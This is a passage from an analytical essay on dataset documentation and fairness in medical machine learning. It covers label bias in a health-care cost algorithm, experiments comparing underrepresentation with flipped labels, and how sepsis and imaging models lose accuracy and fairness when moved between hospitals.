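Obermeyer and colleagues do not give the racial make-up of the developer's national training data. But they also trained their own cost model on the hospital's patients, and it selected even fewer Black patients than the commercial one. Thousands of the hospital's patients were Black, about 12% of the total, which is close to the national share. A reader looking for underrepresentation would therefore have passed this dataset. A fitness-for-context check would have passed it too, because the researchers drew the training and test patients at random from the same hospital.

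A more thorough datasheet might have broken down the averages by race, but these would have been misleading. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Someone checking for discrimination without comparing illness might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, because they had higher costs and slightly higher scores on average and made up 17.7% of those automatically selected, well above their share of the patients.

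Standard subgroup testing would have done no better, because it compares predictions with the recorded label. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), who propose a set of pre-release checks for clinical algorithms in *RISED*, also conclude that standard parity checks could not have flagged this algorithm.

### Two worlds with the same records

The difficulty is a general one. Suppose a file lists each patient's group, age, past spending and spending in the following year. Write N for the cost of the care a person needs and a for the share of that care they receive. The file records only the product:

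C = a × N

In the first world, groups A and B are equally ill and everyone receives all the care they need. In the second, everyone in group B needs 25% more care than in the first world but receives only 80% of it. Because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, each person's recorded spending is the same in both worlds. For a typical patient the figures might be:

| | Care needed | Share received | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
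| Group A, both worlds | $8,000 | 100% | $8,000 |
| Group B, first world | $8,000 | 100% | $8,000 |
| Group B, second world | $10,000 | 80% | $8,000 |

The two worlds produce identical files, so any statistic calculated from the file is the same in both. A test that raises an alarm in the second world will also raise one in the first, where nothing is wrong. Adding more patients or using a more sophisticated test won't change this. The trained model is also the same in both worlds. If the programme is for people who need at least $9,000 of care, the model correctly excludes the typical group B patient in the first world but wrongly does so in the second.

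*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes in general terms between the quality a decision-maker cares about and the recorded data that stand in for it. Because nobody observes the quality directly, any claim of fairness has to assume how the two are related. One possible assumption is that the records are accurate ("what you see is what you get"). Another is that the groups are really alike ("we're all equal"). Both would have been wrong at the hospital, because costs understated Black patients' needs and Black patients were also sicker on average. Allocating places in proportion to their numbers would have given Black patients about 12%, less than the biased algorithm gave them.

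With an assumption in hand, the data can sometimes count against a particular story. *How to be fair?* (2024) starts from a fair world in which both groups have the same rate of good outcomes, and derives which recorded datasets label bias could have produced from it. One of its example datasets probably could not have arisen that way. But somebody has to supply the fair world first. (Experimenters who flip labels on purpose avoid the problem, because they know the true ones.)

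Adding more features doesn't solve the problem either, and can make the model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give the example of two people with equally long arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves predictions of arrest and may worsen predictions of crime. They prove that, in a broad class of models, it is better to drop a feature if its correlations with the recorded label and with the true outcome have opposite signs, with the other features held fixed. A developer can calculate the correlation with the recorded label from the training data, but usually has to assume the correlation with the true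 outcome.

### What breaks the tie

A second measure of health that depends less on how much care people receive can distinguish the two worlds. Blood tests on a sample of both groups would show group B to be sicker in the second world but not in the first. If surveys found that group B often goes without treatment, that would also make the second world much more likely, though its exact numbers would remain unknown.

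The developer was better placed than the two-worlds example suggests. When it repeated the study, it counted chronic conditions in its national data, so it could have made the comparison earlier. But it lacked a reason to treat that count as a better guide to need than cost. The count is also flawed, because people who visit doctors less receive fewer diagnoses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists such underdiagnosis as a source of label bias in medical data. If underdiagnosis affected Black patients more, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one.

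### Who would have noticed

There is still a good case for documentation here. A competent datasheet would have included a line such as "Label: total medical spending in the following year". That line takes a minute to write and identifies the cause of the bias, which a count of patients by race does not. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black Americans get less care for the same illness. Anyone who knew this and read the label could have predicted that Black patients would lose out, though measuring the size of the effect would have required a test.

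A reader who knew about unequal access to care and connected it with the label could therefore have inferred the bias, but it is less clear who that reader would have been. The developer knew what the label was. The Society of Actuaries' evaluators knew that these products predicted cost, and judged them against cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access would affect the scores, that compliance staff may not have known enough about fairness measures, and that clinicians may not have known a low score could reflect undertreatment. This is conjecture, but it is consistent with the fact that the label was widely used and outsiders raised the alarm.

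Evidence from interviews with practitioners is mixed. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked 15 data scientists in health care and education how they choose what to predict. Some quickly spotted flawed labels when asked to consider them. One pointed out that a 12-hour stay in an emergency department may reflect staffing and crowding more than illness. Another had abandoned a model for coeliac disease after realising that only patients who already looked sick had test results to learn from.

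In their own projects, though, the interviewees were often flexible about whether a label measured the right thing and stricter about predictive accuracy, where several had fixed cutoffs. One switched the outcome from heart disease to kidney disease because heart disease was hard to predict. Some reused labels from earlier projects, which is how an industry-wide habit like predicting cost can persist. Such readers would already have a reason to accept a label when they read about it in a datasheet.

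A direct question might catch this problem better than a description of the training data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But its example is this algorithm, so it can't show that the question would have helped someone who had never heard of the case notice the problem.

### Auditing the label before training

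Guerdan and colleagues found only two systems designed specifically to help people construct a label. Most tools are used after the label has been chosen. A more recent method, AEquity, lets developers compare possible labels on a small sample before they train the full model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tested it on the cost case in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white.

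AEquity trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many records the network would need to learn each group well. If that number differs greatly between the Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label may mean different things for the two groups. With total cost as the label, the difference was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using 3% of the data, the method thus selected chronic conditions, the label that Obermeyer and colleagues preferred.

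This result is promising, but the answer to the problem was already known. AEquity is itself a statistic, so it would have the same value in both of the worlds above. It helped here because Gulamali and colleagues had a better label to compare with cost, and they acknowledge that finding one can be expensive and require expert knowledge. A difference between groups also doesn't necessarily mean that a label is wrong. In national survey data, death within five years scored better on AEquity than death within one year, although both labels record actual deaths.

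Bellibatlu and colleagues place their check later, between training and release, and compare the model's scores with an independent measure of need. Essentially the same comparison exposed the bias in the cost algorithm. Most of their other checks result in a pass, fail or inconclusive, but they treat this one as diagnostic only, so a model cannot fail it. Their caution is understandable because the independent measure may be biased too, but someone at the developer or the hospital must then decide how large a gap is too large.

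## An experiment on which data faults make a model unfair

The cost algorithm had a faulty label but no shortage of Black patients, whereas the face programs may have gone wrong partly because of a shortage of darker-skinned women in their training data. These cases differ in too many other ways to show which fault generally does more harm. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues instead damaged seven datasets in known ways and observed the effect on the models. They concluded that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation and that label bias is far more harmful. If they are right, the number of people in each group, which most readers look for in a datasheet, is one of its less useful entries.

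### Removing people and flipping labels

Five of the datasets are tables. Adult, from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The others cover reoffending (Compas), violent crime in US communities (Crime), employment (Folktables) and credit risk (German). The two image datasets are the NIH chest X-rays, labelled with 14 conditions, and Fitzpatrick17k, a set of photographs of skin conditions. For each dataset, the researchers named an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. They defined the "positive" answer as the one that helps a person, such as a high income or a disease that needs attention. They withheld group membership from the models.

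They could vary three things. The underrepresentation factor, u, is the share of the disadvantaged group's records that they removed before training, so u = 1 means that nobody from the group remains. The flip factor, f, is the share of the group's positive labels that they changed to negative:

f = P(recorded as negative | originally positive, disadvantaged group)

The proxy score measures how well the features predict a person's group. A second model guesses the group from the features, and the score is the chance that it correctly tells which person is from which group when given one random person from each. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

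The researchers damaged the training and tuning data but not the test data, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the average gap in true positive rates (the advantaged group's rate minus the other group's), with the strongest proxies at the top. The models are logistic regressions for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Proxy score | No damage | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
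|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, communities classed as not white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
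| Compas, African-American defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, people who are not white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing four-fifths of a group made almost no difference anywhere. Removing the whole group widened the gap for women in Adult and slightly for women in the X-rays, but narrowed it for unmarried people. Flipping all of a group's positive labels did far more damage, leaving the Adult model able to identify 5% of the high-earning women and 60% of the high-earning men.

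A census is unlikely to record every well-paid woman as badly paid, so the column for 20% flips is more informative. High-earning women make up about 3.6% of Adult, so flipping a fifth of their labels changes 0.7% of all the labels in the training data. This produced a gap of 0.21, the same as removing every woman, although women make up about a third of the dataset.

But the case against counting the people from each group in the data is weaker than the table suggests. With a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), removing all the women from Adult raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.30. Removing only 80% of the women still leaves well over a thousand, which may be enough to train a simple model of income.

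### Why proxies make wrong labels worse

The models did not know anyone's group, yet flipped labels in one group often hurt only that group. A little algebra explains how. Suppose that people with a given set of features have the same true chance p of being positive whichever group they belong to. Let s be the chance that someone with those features belongs to the disadvantaged group. After the flips, the chance that such a person's record is positive is

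p × (1 − f × s)

and a model with enough data will learn this number instead of p.

Suppose p = 0.6, f = 0.5 and the model approves anyone who scores above 0.5. If the features reveal group membership, s is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other. The model scores the disadvantaged person 0.3 and refuses them, but scores the other person 0.6 and approves them. If the features reveal nothing about group membership and the disadvantaged group is 30% of the data, s is 0.3 for everyone, so both people score 0.51 and are approved. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) derives much the same result for missed diagnoses. When a group is easy to recognise in the images, missed diagnoses in its training labels lower that group's true positive rate and leave other groups mostly unaffected.

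The table broadly fits this account, since the largest increases from flipping are in the rows with strong proxies. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted the most revealing features from Adult one at a time, the gap grew more slowly as they flipped more labels.

But a model can have a small gap and still do a lot of harm. With f = 0.8 and uninformative features, both people in the example get 0.456 and the model refuses both. Something like this happened with Compas, where a positive means that a defendant did not reoffend. When the researchers flipped all the positives of African-American defendants, the true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for that group and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants, so the gap shrank slightly. A different model, a support vector classifier, predicted that everyone would reoffend, so its gap was exactly zero. Deleting proxies therefore spreads the effect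 of bad labels over everybody, which may be an improvement if the errors are few but doesn't correct them.

Proxies vary a good deal in strength, even within medicine. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports scores from 0.642 to 0.986 across eleven combinations of medical image dataset and group. Images have no column, such as postcode, that someone could delete to remove a proxy, and a model may detect things that a person would not, including a patient's race from an X-ray.

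### Leaving the group out

If some of a group's labels are wrong, it might be better to leave its records out of the training data, because the model would then apply what it learned from everyone else, whose labels are right. To test this, Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and compared training with the whole group against training with none of it.

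In six of the eight comparisons, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it with some labels flipped. For women in the Adult dataset, the difference was only 0.01, but including them had narrowed the gap by 0.13 when no labels were flipped. A modest number of wrong labels therefore cancelled the entire benefit of including them.

It is less certain that leaving a group out is better. The advantage was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for unmarried people (0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06), and they did somewhat better left out even when the labels were untouched. The result is a good reason to check labels before adding more people from a neglected group, but not to exclude anyone. Ceccon and colleagues urge readers not to use their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise reserving scarce, well-labelled records from disadvantaged groups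 for testing, where trustworthy labels matter most.

### The Data Bias Profile

The experiment depended on test data without the injected fault, and a developer who inherits a biased dataset doesn't have such data. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose a Data Bias Profile, three numbers that anyone can calculate from the dataset itself if it records which group each person belongs to.

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's.
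- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It uses a model trained on part of the dataset and asks how reliably the model ranks positives above negatives in the rest.
- The proxy score is the one described above.

Separation difference needs some unpacking. Write A(x, y) for the chance that the model ranks a random positive from group x above a random negative from group y, with a for advantaged and d for disadvantaged. Then

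separation difference = ½ × {[A(a, a) − A(d, d)] + [A(a, d) − A(d, a)]}

The first bracket compares how well the model sorts people within each group, and the second compares pairs drawn from both groups. Flipping labels should raise the total because the disadvantaged group's negatives then include people who look just like its positives.

The researchers tested the three measures on increasingly damaged copies of the datasets. In nearly every dataset, each measure rose with the fault it was designed to detect and stayed roughly flat with the others. The exception was Compas, where separation difference barely changed when labels were flipped.

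This is a decent result for a prototype, but the test was easier than the task a developer faces. A developer has one dataset and one value of each measure, with no undamaged copy for comparison, and Ceccon and colleagues give no thresholds for deciding when a value is too high. The profile of Adult indicates considerable label bias against unmarried people even before the researchers flip any labels. The census labels may be wrong, or high earners may be harder to identify among unmarried people. The researchers concede that it may be impossible to tell a biased record from a real difference between groups, as the example of two worlds with identical files also implies.

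The profile may be more useful for choosing a remedy. It showed strong proxies for marital status in Adult and weak ones for race in Folktables. As the researchers predicted, deleting the most revealing feature made the Adult model much fairer but hardly changed the Folktables model.

More recent detection methods look for individual suspicious labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study images in which annotators have outlined an object, such as a mole. Their method trains models on part of the data, finds pixels in the rest where a model's confident predictions differ from the annotator's labels, and works out whether the outlines for one group tend to be too large or too small. The method needs no outlines known to be correct, but it relies on the model's confident predictions being right, and Parikh and colleagues acknowledge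 that some of the differences may be the model's mistakes. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flags mislabelled records by estimating how training examples influence the model.

### Whether real labels go wrong like this

In the experiment, every positive in the disadvantaged group was equally likely to lose its label, which makes the fault unusually simple. In the formula above, flipping multiplies each group member's chance of a positive label by the same number, 1 − f, so a model that can recognise the group still ranks its members in the right order. A lower cutoff for that group would undo the damage.

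Real errors tend to depend on who the person is. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes a common error in medical labels, in which developers record untested patients as not having the disease. If doctors test one group less often at the same level of risk, more of its sick members are labelled healthy, and which ones depends on what leads doctors to order a test. A model may then rank patients by risk in the wrong order as well as misjudge the level of risk. The health-care algorithm's label had a different error, because it understated need by degrees rather than flipping people from one category to another.

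Other researchers have simulated less tidy errors. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) describes training a model, then flipping the labels of the negative cases in one group that the model scores highest, so the errors fall on the most plausible cases. For *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), researchers trained networks to imitate human ratings of online comments and used the networks' outputs as the biased labels. They did this because few public datasets contain both biased and cleaner labels for the same items. That shortage also makes it hard to check how closely any of these simulations resembles real labeling errors.

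The unaltered test labels were also imperfect. Software had extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found signs of widespread errors in the label "no finding". Such software can assign that label to a report that reads "no change from previous". Ceccon and colleagues call test data "unbiased" only when they added no bias to it.

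The sizes of the gaps in the table therefore probably won't carry over to other datasets, but I expect the mechanism will, because it requires only that the model fits its labels and that the features reveal the group.

### When numbers do matter

Three years before Weng's study, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) used the same NIH X-rays to argue, in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, that representation is very important. They trained networks on sets of 48,568 images that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% female. Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the images came from the minority sex, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. The balanced model did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone. The pattern held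 for three kinds of network and in a second X-ray collection, CheXpert.

This conflicts with the newer experiment less than it seems to. Ceccon and colleagues also found that removing women's X-rays from the training data made the model worse for women, though the effect was smaller. They measured the true positive rate, which is the share of ill patients a model catches, while Larrazabal and colleagues measured how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. A model can become worse at ranking women's X-rays and still catch the same share of ill women if it raises more false alarms.

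Balancing the training data doesn't always close the gap either. Weng and colleagues retrained models on both collections, using one image per patient. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the NIH models did better on men even when all the training images were of women, while the CheXpert models showed the reverse pattern. Cropping out the breasts, which some researchers had blamed for obscuring the lungs, made no real difference. When Weng and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images. Something about that dataset, possibly its labels, caused much of the difference.

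Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before making a prediction. If people with the same diagnosis have similar representations in both groups, the model can learn about one group from examples of the other, and the mix of groups in the training data hardly matters. If the representations are far apart, the model needs examples of both. Among people with the same label, let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a representation falls in any given set. Alloula and colleagues prove that if two models share a representation and differ only in the mix of their later training data, a group's accuracy can differ between them by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy.

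Their experiments agree. A model for reading chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any, while a model for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from a source that it had not seen. In two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by about three percentage points. (A high proxy score does not settle the matter. It shows that the features reveal the group, not that the disease looks different in it.)

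For a reader with a datasheet, the more practical question is how fast errors fall as a group's numbers grow. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model it like this:

error for group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total. Only the group's own records can reduce the first term, while records from any group can reduce the second. δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The researchers estimate the other constants for each group by training on many subsets of the data.

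Removing most of the women from Adult did so little because the estimated p for women in that dataset is only 0.018. At that value, ten times as many women would shrink the first term by only 4%. For animals in a set of small photographs, p is estimated at 0.47, and the same increase would shrink the term by 66%. The formula applies only above a minimum number of records (50 per group for Adult), so it doesn't cover a group that is missing altogether, which is when the gap for women jumped.

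It also implies that, if the constants are the same for every group, the training mix with the lowest average error gives small groups more than their share of the population. With p = 1, a group that is 10% of the population should be 25% of the data. A dataset that matches the population exactly would therefore pass a context check that only compares proportions, but may still have too few people from the minority.

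The formula is not very reliable for planning. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to small pilot samples of book reviews to estimate what share of a new set of 40,000 reviews should come from one genre. Across ten pilots, the estimated share ranged from almost zero to 82%. Rolf and colleagues also assume that the labels are meaningful for all groups, an assumption that Ceccon and colleagues deliberately violated.

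### Bias, variance and noise

Before collecting more data, a developer would like to know whether more data can help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that depends on which training sample happened to be drawn, and more records reduce it. Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error of a model too simple to fit the group, and a more flexible model reduces it. Noise is the error that no model could avoid with the available features, so only new features can reduce it. The unfairness between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

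On the Adult income dataset, Chen and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in missed high earners between men and women by 40%. They estimated that a gap of about 0.04 would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, possibly because the features explain men's salaries better in those jobs. More detailed job data might narrow that gap, but adding more people with the same features would not. For reviews of books by male and female authors, however, they estimated that sampling more reviews of books by the less represented sex could remove the whole gap.

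Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude provenance and historical bias in labels from their analysis, and the split can mislead if the labels are wrong. Suppose a set of women are all truly positive, but 80% of them are recorded as negative. The best prediction according to the records is then negative for all of them. The method counts the disagreement with the other 20% of records as noise, but the prediction is wrong for every woman, so collecting new features to reduce the noise would waste money.

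So the evidence that representation matters applies when the labels are sound and the group is either very small or differs from other groups in the model's input data. When the labels are faulty and the features reveal group membership, the flipping experiment is the better guide.

### Which lines of a datasheet to read first

A reader of the documentation should therefore start with the label, checking what it records, who or what assigned it, and what the dataset's makers did with people who had no result. Lines such as "Software extracted the labels from radiology reports" and "untested patients count as healthy" are reasons to worry about errors. But a reader can't tell from either line whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. That takes knowledge of the clinic or a second look at a sample of cases.

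Summary statistics are a poor way to detect faulty labels. Flipping a fifth of the positive (high-income) labels for women in the Adult dataset lowers their recorded rate of high incomes from 11.4% to 9.1%. A reader who saw only the second figure would have no reason to doubt it, since women earned less than men in 1994.

The next thing to check is the size of each group, preferably given as numbers of people and broken down by outcome. Women made up 9% of Adult, which was enough because there were more than a thousand of them. If women made up 9% of a few hundred patients, there might be only two or three women with the disease. After that, the feature list is worth checking for proxies, although for images the proxy score has to come from a trained model. A high score isn't evidence of unfairness by itself, but it makes the answer about the label more important.

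## Medical models moved to hospitals they were not built for

A model trained on sound labels and enough records from every group can still fail at a hospital in another city. The patients, the equipment, or how an illness appears in the records may differ. Medicine offers good evidence on this because researchers have run the same models at several hospitals and compared the output with patients' outcomes. The largest studies measure accuracy for patients in general, while a smaller number measure whether a model that was fair in one place stays fair in another.

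### A sepsis alert that missed two cases in three

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that gives every inpatient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

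In 2021 Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 people, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, but the AUROC at Michigan was 0.63.

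When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It caught only 183 cases in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

The difference between the two sets of figures may have more to do with how sepsis was labelled than with Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, including cases they are already treating. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two teams had defined sepsis differently.

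Researchers have to keep the model and the definition the same to isolate the effect of the hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) did so in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, at four US health systems where the original version was running in the background. That version's formula is fixed, so every site had the same model. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The higher figure is as good as any Epic had reported, and the lower one is close to the 2021 result.

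### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained the new version and switched to it. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, and it performed better than the old version at every site.

The scores were much less consistent. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. Part of that difference may come from the retraining, since each site had its own copy of the model. Epic suggests starting at 25, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At that setting, Michigan would have caught fewer than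 60% of its cases and Emory more.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local retraining at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, the usual method. When they instead judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. So a vendor and a hospital can both correctly report very different accuracy for the same model.

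As of August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major departures from that pattern. This is reassuring, but they measured accuracy by AUROC, which describes how well a model ranks people within a group, and a hospital applies one alert threshold to everybody. In the Boston data, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, so the model ranked the younger patients better. But at a threshold of 25 it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older group. An audit that reports only the AUROC would not show this gap. Sepsis is ten times rarer in the younger group, so few of those patients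 reach a high score. A lower threshold for them would catch more cases but raise more false alarms, and whether that would be fairer is for clinicians to debate.

### Fair at one site and unfair at the next

Lost accuracy becomes societal bias when one group loses more of it than others. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information, using 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other American cases from the same service, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

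They then worked out what had changed. The Colombian patients were a little older (a median age of 44, against 40), and the sex ratio was about the same. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed clearly in frequency between the two groups. The photographs also differed between the groups, even for patients with the same condition, age and sex.

The last of these differences bears directly on fairness. A model computes its output from the features X, so a group's true positive rate depends only on what the features of its ill members look like. If

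P_train(X | Y, G) = P_deploy(X | Y, G)

then every group keeps its true and false positive rates after the move, and the gaps between groups stay as they were. In words, patients from the same group with the same diagnosis must look alike to the model in both places. The Colombian photographs broke that condition.

A model can also become less fair when it moves between units of the same hospital. In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients from a Boston hospital's general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on patients from the hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1% to 2.7%. The researchers also tried correcting the predictions so that all age groups in the general units had equal error rates. This reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7% to 0.8% in the general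 units, but in the cardiac units the gap rose to 11.4%. A developer could have documented this correction accurately and still widened the gap among cardiac patients.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the problem on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston collection, using various methods for reducing unfairness, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured the errors that leave an ill patient untreated, which means missed cases for a model that detects a disease and false all-clears for one that declares an X-ray clear.

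Several of the methods closed the gaps between groups on the Boston images with little loss of accuracy. The researchers then tested whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, using 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. Fairness carried over in the other eight, and for one of them (fluid around the lungs, compared by age) the correlation was 0.98. Overall accuracy carried over well in every case, which might lead a hospital to assume that fairness does too.

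One of their models was moved in the other direction, from a Stanford collection to the Boston one. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women differed by only 0.1 points. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

### Race in an X-ray

One possible reason for these failures is that a model uses signs of a patient's group as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Suppose Black patients at the training hospital have enlarged hearts more often than white patients. A model that can recognise race could improve its predictions there by scoring Black patients higher. At a hospital without that difference, the same adjustment would cause extra errors that affect the two groups unequally.

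Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, something radiologists have generally believed nobody can do. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

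The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation for the networks' performance but did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. The networks still performed well after the researchers filtered the images until a person could see no anatomy, and a ninth of an image was usually enough for them to perform well.

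*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Models could predict age and sex accurately but not race, and their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The ability to predict race therefore varies with the type of image. The explanation may not matter much to a hospital that is thinking of buying a model, because those other characteristics can also be distributed differently among its own patients.

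A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it for diagnosis. To look for a connection, Yang and colleagues measured how well the internal representations of disease-detection models predicted patients' age, race and sex. Models that encoded more about a patient's group tended to have larger fairness gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age when the task was to declare an X-ray clear. When the researchers selected a model using only data from the original hospital, choosing the one that encoded the least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This is a correlation across many models, so it may not hold for any single one.

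A datasheet for an X-ray collection could accurately state that the files contain no record of race. A reader would find that reassuring, and before 2022 most radiologists probably would have too.

### Two hospitals that match on paper

A comparison on paper between the training data and the new hospital can reveal that the data contain no patients over 80, that the scanners are different, or that a disease is four times as common in one place as in the other. Any of these differences is a reason to doubt that the model will work there, but finding none of them is much weaker evidence that it will.

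A hypothetical model flags everyone with a fever. Two hospitals each have 100 patients from group B, of whom 30 have a fever and 30 have the infection the model is meant to find.

| Group B | Patients at each hospital | Infected, first hospital | Infected, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| No fever | 70 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The model catches 24 of group B's 30 infected patients at the first hospital (80%), but 15 of 30 at the second (50%). Perhaps group B's patients at the second hospital more often take medicine that lowers a fever, and a harmless virus is giving others a fever. If the model catches 80% of group A's infections at both hospitals, the second hospital has a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups that the first did not have.

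The features and the number of infections are identical at the two hospitals, so this is purely concept shift. Detecting it requires records from the second hospital that include the correct diagnoses.

A theorem makes the same point for models in general. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of a model h after a move:

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d + λ

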